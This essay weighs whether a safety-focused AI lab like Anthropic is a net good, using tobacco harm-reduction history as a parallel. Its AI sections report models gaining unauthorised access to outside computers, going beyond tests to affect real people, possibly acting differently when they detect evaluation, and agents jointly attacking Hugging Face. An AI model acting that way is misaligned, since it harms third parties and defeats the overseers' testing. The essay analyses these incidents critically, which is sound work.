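The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) explains that the last of these would horrify the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of trying to consolidate power.

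The size of the lead can be set against the time lost to racing. As an illustration, let L be the number of months the careful lab can spend on safety at the end, and A the number of months by which its presence brought the end forward. Research on nearly finished superintelligence may be worth more than research on today's models, so let w be the value of a late month relative to an early one. The lab's presence adds useful preparation only if

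w × L > A

If a lab speeds up the industry by three months and has a one-month lead, a late month must be worth more than three early months for the lab to do more good than harm. If its lead is six months, a late month must be worth more than half an early month. This calculation leaves out any improvement in rivals' safety and assumes that the lab will stop when the time comes.

Amodei's own reasoning implies that A matters. In September 2026 he said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). By that reasoning, losing a year to competition would be very harmful.

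A lab could also test whether its rivals would keep racing if it stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab halts its capabilities work, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows, which limits what it can lose. Irving admits that companies may not be any more willing to promise this than a plain pause, because they would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were following. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls, so short halts are at least possible.

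Without a test of this kind, every competitor can argue that the industry would go ahead anyway. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to do the job more carefully. Each new lab could justify itself by pointing to the labs already racing, and it then became another rival that the next lab could cite.

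## Whether the safer product is really safer, and whether outsiders can tell

Both sides of this argument assume that somebody can tell how safe the company's product is. Smokers and health officials misjudged the safety of cigarettes for decades, while people inside the tobacco companies often knew better.

### From Kent to "light"

Lorillard launched Kent cigarettes in 1952, when the public was starting to hear that smoking caused lung cancer. It advertised Kent's "Micronite" filter as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". The filter contained crocidolite, one of the most dangerous forms of asbestos, until 1956. William Longo and two colleagues tested surviving packs on a smoking machine and reported in 1995 that the smoke contained asbestos fibres. The clearest harm was to the people who made the filters. In 1989 James Talcott and colleagues traced 33 men who had worked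 at the Massachusetts filter factory in 1953 and found that 28 had died, compared with about eight expected deaths.

Asbestos traps fine particles well, so Lorillard may have believed its own advertisements. But the filter added a hazard that tar measurements would not have detected. The Kent brand still sold well. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023), which collected old design and sales figures from Philip Morris's internal files, reports sales of 38.2 billion Kent cigarettes in 1960.

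Filtered cigarettes went from 1.4% of American sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade. Many of them made little difference, even when smoked by a testing machine. In Philip Morris's own tests in 1960, a filtered Marlboro gave off 27 mg of particles, a filtered Kool 30 mg, and an unfiltered Camel 28 mg. By 1990 the readings had fallen to 16 mg for Marlboro and 22 mg for Camel. By then a Marlboro also contained about 15% less tobacco and had small air holes in its filter.

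The air holes in the filters explain much of what went wrong with "light" cigarettes. The standard American test used a machine that took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, whatever the cigarette. The holes let fresh air into each puff, so the machine collected less tar and nicotine. But smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so they puffed harder and more often, or lit another cigarette. Their lips and fingers also covered some of the holes.

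Suppose the machine takes ten puffs, totalling 350 millilitres, and collects 8 mg of tar. A smoker who takes 14 puffs of 50 millilitres draws 700 millilitres through the same cigarette and gets roughly 16 mg, even with every ventilation hole open. Researchers call this heavier puffing compensation. The packet correctly reports the machine's result, but people don't smoke the way the machine does. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* concludes that people who switched to low-yield brands did not substantially change their exposure to tar and nicotine.

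Cigarette companies noticed this early. According to Cummings and colleagues, Philip Morris's research director wrote in 1961 that smokers who changed to a high-filtration cigarette too often ended up smoking more to get the same delivery as before. Someone at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, noted in a 1976 memo that smokers of filtered cigarettes were getting at least as much tar and nicotine as from unfiltered ones, but had switched because filtered cigarettes seemed less risky. Yet in 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful.

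In 2001, forty years after the Philip Morris memo, the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in its Monograph 13. It concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no convincing benefit to public health.

In August 2006, in United States v. Philip Morris, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the big American cigarette companies had broken the federal racketeering law, partly by marketing light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers would compensate. She ordered them to stop using words like "light" and "low-tar". One of the defendants was Altria, which then still owned Philip Morris International.

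Several studies since the 1960s have found less lung cancer among people who smoke filtered cigarettes. Cummings and colleagues suspect this is at least partly because filtered cigarettes contain less tobacco. But the US Surgeon General and the National Cancer Institute still regard filters as "unproved in reducing harms to the average smoker", according to *Effects of Unfiltered Cigarettes on Smoking Behavior and Toxicant Exposure*. Testing also remains a problem. *Protecting public health and the environment* reports that a Rotterdam court accepted that the international standard machine test understates what smokers take in.

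### Heated tobacco and e-cigarettes

Heated tobacco is a much bigger change than a filter. In 2018 Nadja Mallock and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which is independent of the industry, tested heated sticks on a machine. Compared with cigarettes, the sticks gave off about 80% to 95% less of the aldehydes tested, which irritate the lungs, and 97% to 99% less of several volatile compounds such as benzene. Nicotine levels were in a similar range.

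Compensation could not plausibly cancel reductions this large. To offset a 95% cut, a smoker would have to inhale 20 times as much aerosol, and would have little reason to, since each stick already supplies enough nicotine.

The comparison depends on which chemicals are measured, though. In 2018, Gideon St Helen and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, analyzed Philip Morris International's own data and found that 56 substances not on the FDA's list of harmful constituents were at higher levels in IQOS aerosol than in cigarette smoke. Nobody knows how harmful many of these are at such doses. They probably don't outweigh the large cuts in known poisons, but they are worth checking, because Kent's supposedly safer filters contained asbestos in the 1950s.

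Lower levels of toxic substances in the aerosol lead to lower levels in the body. Cochrane, a network of researchers that pools medical trials, published a review of heated tobacco by Harry Tattan-Birch and colleagues in 2022. It covered 11 randomised safety trials with 2,666 participants. People who switched to heated tobacco were exposed to lower levels of toxic substances than people who kept smoking, but to higher levels of some of them than people who gave up tobacco. Tobacco companies paid for all 11 trials. The median follow-up was 13 weeks, so the trials provided almost no evidence about disease.

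Researchers have tried to fill the gap by measuring early signs of damage, such as inflammation and changes in blood fats. Stanton Glantz looked at Philip Morris International's American trial data in 2018 and found no detectable difference between IQOS users and smokers on 23 of 24 such measures. The company then ran a trial in which 984 American smokers either switched to IQOS or kept smoking for six months. All eight of its main measures moved in the direction they move when people quit, and five of the changes were statistically significant. The later trial is stronger evidence because it was bigger and longer, but the company ran it itself.

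Even a reliable cut in exposure does not reduce disease proportionally. Allan Hackshaw and colleagues pooled 141 long-term studies in 2018 and found that smoking one cigarette a day carries about 40% to 50% of the extra risk of heart disease that comes with smoking twenty. So smoking 95% fewer cigarettes removes only about half of that extra risk. Lung cancer risk follows the dose more closely and also depends on how many years a person has smoked. In 2020, the FDA let Philip Morris International advertise IQOS as reducing exposure but not as reducing disease.

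Independent researchers have some evidence on disease itself. In 2021 Seulggi Choi and colleagues used the health records of more than five million South Korean men to study heart disease and strokes. Men who had given up cigarettes but used heated tobacco or e-cigarettes had lower rates of both than men who kept smoking, but higher rates than men who had quit without these products. This fits the idea that the products are harmful, but less so than cigarettes. However, the men chose what to use, and those who switched may have differed in other ways. Heated tobacco in its current form also hasn't been on sale long enough to show much about cancer.

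E-cigarettes have been studied in more trials, and the evidence depends less on the industry. The January 2025 update of Cochrane's review on e-cigarettes and quitting covered 90 studies with about 29,000 participants. Cancer Research UK funded the review, and public bodies paid for several of the main trials. The researchers found no clear evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes cause serious harm, but the longest follow-up was two years. That is too short to measure cancer risk, so the Royal College of Physicians' 2016 figure of about 5% of the harm of smoking is an expert judgement based mostly on what the aerosol contains.

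For a smoker who switches completely, r in the break-even formula is very likely above zero for both products. It is large for exposure to known toxicants but less certain for disease, and for heart disease it may be well below the 90% or more expected from the chemistry. Outsiders could work out much of this without the company's help, because anyone can buy and test the product.

### What AI has in place of a smoking machine

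The nearest equivalent in AI is an evaluation, a set of tasks or situations that a tester gives a model to see what it can do and how it behaves. As with the smoking machine, the conditions are artificial. Unlike a cigarette, a model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of the company's periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models, lists the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation.

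Tests also become less precise as models improve. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. According to The Decoder, when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos, only five of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so it could not give a precise figure for a model that strong.

An AI evaluation can overstate a product's danger as well as understate it. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them, while the public gets the version with safeguards. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened in tests of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access,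 but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A more secure test would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed how the model behaved once it had the chance. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

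OpenAI's best-known incident of the year looks worse than Anthropic's incidents, because many of OpenAI's agents took part together in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic describes separate episodes. But the number of incidents at each company is a poor comparison, because it depends on how hard the company looks. Anthropic found three of its four cases in a search of about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth while gathering records for METR, and then searched about 481 million more without finding anything else as severe. To compare accident rates, an outsider would need similar searches at both companies and some idea of how many risky tests each had run.

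Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Letting in an outside assessor once therefore does not set Anthropic apart from its main rivals.

Anthropic's safeguards have had gaps that no customer could have noticed. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million chats with its contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

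### METR and the factor of two

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own safety several times in 2026, with growing access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

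METR (2026) based its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, is based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

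The most revealing check came in November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has a threshold for this in its responsible scaling policy, its published rules on the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. The company crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

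Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

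In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Like the tobacco companies, Anthropic gave a less reassuring account in private than in public. But the gap was much smaller, and it became public within three months because Anthropic had shown METR the private version, while the cigarette companies' memos stayed secret for decades.

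Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for a lab worried about racing, but the redactions would also protect its business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself.

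### Which sacrifices are informative

When outsiders can't fully inspect a product, they can look at what the company gives up for safety. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find the degree too hard to get. Likewise, a company's action is evidence that it cares about safety if a company that cared less would not have taken it.

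Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds that the company is careful = old odds × (chance a careful company acts this way ÷ chance a careless one does)

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would take some step, seeing the company take it raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 86%. If the figures are 90% and 80%, the probability rises to only 53%. By this standard, Philip Morris International's $14 billion of spending on smoke-free products is weak evidence that it cares about health, because a company that cared only about profit would also invest in a product that sells so well.

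The same test applies to Amodei's October 2026 exchange with Nathan Calvin, which followed the leak of an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Calvin had listed nine Anthropic actions that did not fit its brand, and Amodei replied with his nine costly decisions. Mowshowitz sets out both lists.

Calvin's first four items are about scale. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and has Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they came before his call for the industry to slow down. He is right that they reveal little about sincerity, because any lab trying to stay at the frontier would do much the same. But they do matter for whether Anthropic speeds up the race.

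The next two changes are more informative. Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. It also wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models that it uses only internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary flexibility. A careful company might well decide that it can't keep a promise to stop while its rivals race, so dropping the promise doesn't prove bad faith. But a careless company would almost certainly have dropped it too, and outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the decision as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". Khlaaf also thinks the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots, including harm from ordinary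 errors.

Calvin's last three items are about what Anthropic told other people. One is the remark about second place, which mostly restates a strategy that Amodei defends openly. Another is a letter telling Congress that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own finding of faults in the models. The third is the leaked bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic had not meant the public to see it, so it is probably better evidence of the company's priorities than a press release would be. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled all three better.

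His own list is also uneven:

| What Anthropic did | Would a company that cared less have done it? | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Backed California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular | Perhaps, if it expected to cope with the law more easily than its rivals | Somewhat |
| Blocked many biology questions | Probably not to this extent, since it annoys customers | Fairly, despite the contractor gap |
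| Held back its Mythos-class models for about four months | Probably not for so long, unless something else forced it | Fairly |
| Published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Yes, since an essay costs little | Hardly at all |
| Refused some military uses | Probably not | Very, but about misuse |
| Supported limits on chip exports | Perhaps, since they also hold back Chinese competitors | Slightly |
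| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Perhaps not, since it gives up revenue | Somewhat, but mostly about geopolitics |
| Published long safety reports | It would have published shorter and more flattering ones | Very |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Probably not | Very about generosity, little about safety |

The military dispute is the easiest sacrifice for an outsider to verify. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a fight over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The company lost an important customer and made enemies in government. But the dispute was about how a customer may use Claude, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic can keep a more capable model under control.

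The Mythos delay is more relevant. Outsiders can check the release date, but they must take Amodei's word for when the model was ready and how much of a lead the company lost. The lead seems to have been valuable, because Constantin reports that by October Anthropic was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Mowshowitz suspects that circumstances sometimes left Anthropic no choice, and if that happened here, the delay would be a weaker signal.

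The safety reports are the best evidence on the list because they contain so much bad news. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in its biological safeguards and a model it has no plans to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to, though his view assumes that it isn't silently leaving out the worst. The factor of two shows that Anthropic can also shade a figure in an otherwise frank report.

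If Amodei's race to the top makes safety profitable, a company that cares only about money will also publish safety reports and delay a risky model, so outsiders will learn less from such signals about which companies are careful. Even a sincere company can be wrong about its product's safety, as Lorillard may have been about Kent. Outsiders would learn more about a model's safety by testing it themselves, including versions the company has not released.

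## Whether the safer product replaces the dangerous one or adds to it

Japan offers one of the best chances to measure displacement, because heated tobacco caught on quickly there and reached some regions before others.

### Japan's cigarette sales

Philip Morris International tested IQOS in Nagoya in 2014, added more prefectures in 2015 and sold it throughout Japan from April 2016. Michal Stoklosa and four colleagues used this staggered launch in a study published in 2020. They compared its timing with monthly cigarette sales from supermarkets and convenience stores in 11 regions, and found that sales turned down when IQOS arrived in each one. According to the Cochrane review *Heated tobacco products for smoking cessation and reducing smoking prevalence*, monthly sales per person were rising by 0.10 to 0.14 cigarettes each month before IQOS, depending on the statistical method, and fell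 by 0.63 to 0.66 each month afterwards.

A national event, such as a tax rise, can't easily explain a decline that starts at different times in different places. But the company chose the order of the launches, and may have started where smokers were most willing to switch. The staggered launch lasted only about a year and a half. After that, every region had IQOS, leaving none for comparison, so the method is better for explaining how the decline began than why it continued. Shop sales data also don't identify who bought which products. The Cochrane reviewers rated the study at moderate risk of bias.

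Cummings, Nahhas and Sweanor (2020), in *What Is Accounting for the Rapid Decline in Cigarette Sales in Japan?*, used yearly national sales figures for Japan, partly from Philip Morris International. Cigarette sales fell from 182.3 billion in 2015 to 120.9 billion in 2019, while heated tobacco sales rose from almost nothing to 37.1 billion sticks. The paper puts the average fall in cigarette sales at 3.1% a year before heated tobacco was introduced and 16.4% a year afterward.

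The second figure looks too high, because the paper's own sales table shows no annual fall of more than 13%. In that table, sales fell by an average of about 1.7% a year from 2011 to 2015 and 11.4% a year from 2016 to 2019. *Recent Trends in Cigarette and HTP Use in Japan* (Issabakhsh, Gravely and colleagues, 2025) cites a later update by Cummings and others that fits these numbers better, with a fall per person of 1.5% a year before 2015 and 10.5% a year from 2015 to 2018. All these figures show the decline speeding up a great deal, but the Cochrane reviewers rated the 2020 paper at serious risk of bias because it estimated the earlier trend from only five yearly points.

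The table also gives a rough estimate of how many cigarettes heated tobacco replaced. If cigarette sales had kept falling by 1.7% a year after 2015, people in Japan would have bought about 170 billion cigarettes in 2019. They bought 49 billion fewer, along with 37 billion heated sticks. If we assume the earlier decline was 3.1% a year instead, the shortfall was about 40 billion. So for every 100 heated sticks sold, people bought about 107 to 133 fewer cigarettes than the earlier trend implied. These figures show no sign that heated tobacco increased total use.

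A ratio above 100 suggests something else was also reducing smoking. Japan raised its tobacco tax in October 2018 and began to restrict indoor smoking soon after. The decline was already steep in 2017, so neither measure could have started it. Prices were also low. *Trends and Determinants of Cigarette Tax Increases in Japan* reports that a pack of the most popular brand cost less in Japan than in all but one of the 38 OECD countries, and about a quarter of the price in New Zealand.

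By 2023 cigarette sales were 52.7% below their 2011 level, at roughly 92 billion a year. The decline slowed to 7.3% a year after 2018, as heated tobacco grew more slowly. The pandemic may also have slowed the decline. *Changes in tobacco sales before, during, and after the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests that people stocked up, or that stress and time at home led some to smoke more. Combined sales of cigarettes and heated tobacco fell by 19% between 2011 and 2019, half the fall in cigarettes alone.

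Heated tobacco has since overtaken cigarettes in Japan. It made up about 53% of the country's nicotine market in the first quarter of 2026, and IQOS alone had 34.9%, according to Philip Morris International (2026). Some customers were stocking up before a price rise on 1 April, and the company estimates that without this its heated tobacco sales in Japan would have grown by 5.9% instead of 10.4%.

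Japan may be an unusually favourable case. Shops there can't legally sell e-cigarettes with nicotine, so heated tobacco had little competition from other substitutes. Issabakhsh and colleagues also point out that Philip Morris International had only about 23% of Japan's cigarette market before IQOS, while Japan Tobacco had about 60%. Most of the smokers Philip Morris could win were therefore buying other companies' cigarettes. A company that already sells most of a country's cigarettes has much less reason to persuade smokers to stop buying them.

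### Smokers who use both

If a smoker goes from 20 cigarettes a day to 10 and adds 10 heated tobacco sticks, this counts as displacement in sales data. But the health gain may be small, since even one cigarette a day carries nearly half the extra heart disease risk of 20. The number of people who switch completely therefore matters.

Japanese surveys give conflicting evidence on whether heated tobacco replaces cigarettes or adds to them. In the government's 2023 health survey, about 23% of people who used heated tobacco also smoked cigarettes, compared with about 60% in online surveys. The online surveys also found a much higher overall smoking rate, about 19% compared with 11%, and the rate they measured had stopped falling.

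Issabakhsh and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the government and online surveys differ. The government's interviewers visit households and may reach too many people who live with their families, while online panels tend to include too many people who live alone. The government also changed its questions in 2018, and some people who use heated tobacco don't call it smoking. Falling cigarette sales fit the government survey more easily, but they could also fit the online surveys if many smokers were using both products and cutting down on cigarettes without quitting.

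One online survey followed the same people from 2017 to 2018. Of those who smoked at the start, 7.6% had switched entirely to heated tobacco a year later, 17.9%, more than twice as many, were using it alongside cigarettes, and 9.9% had given up both. Of those who had never smoked, only 0.9% took up heated tobacco, alone or with cigarettes, and 1.2% took up cigarettes only.

Philip Morris International's own surveys did not find the growth in total use that critics feared. In *Trends in prevalence and patterns of use of a heated tobacco product*, the share of Japanese adults using any tobacco or nicotine product went from 18.5% to 18.2% over three years, while smoking fell from 17.6% to 16.0%. But the share of users who used only one type of product fell from 82% to 70%, so more people were using more than one type.

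### JUUL

James Monsees and Adam Bowen were smokers and design students at Stanford when they began working on an alternative to cigarettes in about 2005. Ten years later their company launched JUUL, a small e-cigarette that used nicotine salts to deliver a strong dose without much harshness. They said they wanted to eliminate cigarettes, and unlike Philip Morris International, they had no cigarette sales to protect. This makes JUUL the closest tobacco parallel to an outsider entering a dangerous industry with a mission.

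JUUL's early advertising used young-looking models, and the company sold flavours such as mango. By late 2018 it had about three quarters of the e-cigarette sales that American shops recorded. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the US government runs every year, asks high-school students whether they have used each product in the past 30 days:

| Year | Vaped | Smoked cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
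| 2015 | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 8.1% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

In December 2018 Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL. Critics saw this as proof that JUUL had joined the industry it had set out to destroy. Most of the rise in youth vaping came before the deal or within a few months of it, so Altria's investment can't have been the main cause. JUUL had a sincere aim and was still independent when it sold a great deal of nicotine to teenagers, who were not the customers it said it wanted. By the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250 million, and it gave up the shares the following year.

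Most of the new vaping among teenagers did not replace smoking. Between 2017 and 2019 the share of high-school students who vaped rose by 15.8 percentage points, while the share who smoked fell by 1.8. Even if vaping caused that entire fall, it replaced smoking for only about one new vaper in nine. By the break-even test, that is enough to reduce total harm if vaping is a twentieth as harmful as smoking, but far too few if it is half as harmful. The comparison is crude, because many of these students vaped on only a few days a month, and some might otherwise have started smoking later.

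Over the next five years, teenage vaping fell by almost 20 percentage points, and teenage smoking also fell, to 1.7%. This counts against the idea that vaping was holding smoking down.

Adult smoking fell too, from about 15% in 2015 to under 12% in 2022, but it had been falling for decades. The evidence that e-cigarettes replace cigarettes is better for adults who are trying to quit. The Cochrane review of e-cigarettes estimates that 8 to 11 of every 100 people who use them to stop smoking will succeed, compared with about 6 of every 100 who use patches, gum or similar products. JUUL probably helped some adults stop and also drew in many teenagers who would not have smoked, and national averages can't separate the two groups.

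### Gateway or common liability

The gateway hypothesis is that vaping leads teenagers on to cigarettes, which would make it more harmful. In 2017 Samir Soneji and colleagues pooled nine studies that had followed about 17,000 teenagers and young adults who didn't smoke at the start. About 30% of those who had tried e-cigarettes went on to try cigarettes, compared with about 8% of those who hadn't. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds were still about three and a half times as high.

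The rival explanation, common liability, is that some teenagers are more likely to try anything because of their temperament, their friends, or parents who smoke. They would have tried cigarettes anyway, and happened to try e-cigarettes first. Sooyong Kim and Arielle Selya tested this in 2020 by comparing American students who were similar on many such risk factors. Most of the link between vaping and smoking disappeared, and current vaping no longer clearly predicted current smoking.

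Researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to vape, so observational studies will probably never settle whether vaping leads to smoking. Surveys may also miss some differences between teenagers who vape and those who don't, which would leave part of the link between vaping and smoking unexplained even if vaping didn't lead to smoking.

Population trends give a rougher test. If the gateway effect were large, smoking should have risen a year or two after vaping did. Kenneth Warner, David Levy and colleagues found in 2019 that smoking among young Americans had fallen faster after about 2014, when vaping became common. This is strong evidence against a large gateway effect, though the general decline could hide a small one. Common liability probably explains most of the link between vaping and smoking.

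### When governments restrict e-cigarettes

Limits on e-cigarettes provide another test. They should reduce smoking if vaping leads people to smoke, and increase it if people vape instead of smoking.

Most of the economic studies have found that e-cigarettes replace cigarettes. In 2015 Abigail Friedman of Yale University compared American states that banned e-cigarette sales to minors with states that had not yet, and found that the bans increased smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds. Henry Saffer and colleagues studied Minnesota's heavy tax on e-cigarettes and estimated in 2020 that about 32,400 more adults there would have quit smoking without it.

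In 2023 Friedman, Alex Liber and two colleagues used shop sales to study restrictions on e-cigarette flavours. For each 0.7-millilitre pod of liquid that shops didn't sell because of a restriction, they sold about 15 more cigarettes. JUUL's makers used to describe a pod of that size as roughly equal to a pack of 20. By that measure, smoking replaced about three quarters of the lost vaping.

At least one study in this group is unconvincing. In 2021 Friedman reported that smoking among San Francisco's high-school students had risen, relative to other places, after the city banned flavoured tobacco, but other researchers pointed out that the students had answered the survey before the city began to enforce the ban. The effect of a restriction also depends on which products it covers. Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes along with flavoured e-cigarettes, and its cigarette sales fell, though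 some smokers crossed into New Hampshire to buy cigarettes.

These studies measure the effect of restricting a product that people already use, which isn't quite the same as the effect of introducing it. A teenager who would never have smoked in 2015 may have become dependent on nicotine through vaping by 2019, and may buy cigarettes if vapes disappear. A restriction could therefore increase smoking even where e-cigarettes had mostly added new nicotine users.

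### Sweden

The record for snus is much longer. In 2003, Jonathan Foulds and colleagues described how Swedish men had moved from cigarettes to snus. Between 1976 and 2002, daily smoking among men fell from 40% to 15%, while daily snus use rose from about 10% to 23%. Few women used snus at the time, and their smoking fell less, from 34% to 20%.

Men and women faced the same taxes, warnings and smoking bans, so women provide a rough comparison group. Smoking fell by 25 percentage points among men and 14 among women. The 11-point difference is close to the 13-point rise in men's snus use, as one would expect if most of the new snus use had replaced smoking. But men started from a higher level and might have quit in larger numbers anyway. The fall among women also shows that a country can cut smoking substantially without a substitute.

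Snus doesn't seem to have led many men to cigarettes. Ramström and Foulds found in 2006 that 20% of men who started with snus later became daily smokers, compared with 47% of other men. A common liability to tobacco use can't easily explain this, because it would make men who try one tobacco product more likely to try another.

Only about one Swedish adult in twenty now smokes every day, one of the lowest rates in Europe. The decline took several decades, and for most of that time nobody was campaigning to get smokers to switch. Total nicotine use has stayed high. Nicotine pouches have recently become popular among young Swedish women, many of whom belong to a generation that hardly smokes, so pouches may be adding to nicotine use more than snus did.

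### Philip Morris International's own volumes

Philip Morris International's total shipments grew by 1.4% in 2025, to 786.5 billion units, according to its annual results. Its cigarette shipments fell by 1.5%, or about 9 billion, while its shipments of smoke-free products grew by 12.8%, or about 20 billion. That is about two more smoke-free units for each cigarette it stopped selling. Many of those units may have replaced other companies' cigarettes, as happened in Japan, so the figures don't show that people used more nicotine overall.

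Philip Morris's cigarette shipments fell by 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an unusually strong quarter the year before. In the second quarter they rose by 1.1% from a year earlier, to 156.9 billion, with growth in Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt (Kanatt and Rumney, 2026, *Philip Morris to lift Zyn investment, cigarette demand drives earnings beat*). Shipments for the half-year were about 2% lower than the year before. In April the company had forecast a fall of around 3% for the full year.

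Smoke-free products brought in 43% of Philip Morris International's revenue in the first quarter but made up only about a quarter of units sold, because the company earns more from each one. Their share of revenue fell to just over 40% by the third quarter, according to Insider Monkey. A year earlier it was about 41%, or $4.4 billion of $10.8 billion, according to the results the company published at the time. Revenue share is a poor measure of displacement because it can rise when the company raises prices or buys another business.

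The company says that more than 43 million people used its smoke-free products at the end of 2025, and that "many" of them had moved away from cigarettes or cut down a lot. That wording combines people who switched completely with people who still smoke as well. The company's earlier reporting was more precise. It estimated that 17.8 million of its 24.9 million IQOS users had stopped smoking by the end of 2022, so nearly three in ten had not.

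If smoke-free products were replacing the company's cigarettes, its cigarette sales should fall faster than those of rivals that sell fewer such products. Mehegan and colleagues compared it with British American Tobacco. In 2022 smoke-free and other non-cigarette products made up about 32% of Philip Morris International's revenue and 15% of British American Tobacco's. The average yearly changes in cigarette sales were:

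| | 2013–2020 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris International | −3.7% | −0.8% |
| British American Tobacco | −1.8% | −3.0% |
| World market outside China | −2.6% | −0.7% |

Cigarette sales at Philip Morris International (PMI) fell about twice as fast as at British American Tobacco (BAT) before 2020, but much more slowly afterwards, even though PMI's smoke-free business had grown. The two companies sell in different places, which may explain part of this. Smoke-free products can replace cigarettes in Japan while the same company sells more cigarettes in Egypt. Between 2020 and 2022, PMI's cigarette sales rose by 3.0% a year in the Middle East and Africa, while BAT's fell there. Two years is also a short period, but the comparison does not consistently support the idea that a bigger smoke-free business makes a company's cigarette sales fall faster.

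### Customers, money and chips in AI

Claude displaces ChatGPT when a business moves its work from one to the other. It adds to the industry when the business used no AI before, or keeps ChatGPT and pays for Claude as well. Investment and computing power that would not have entered the industry without Anthropic also add to it.

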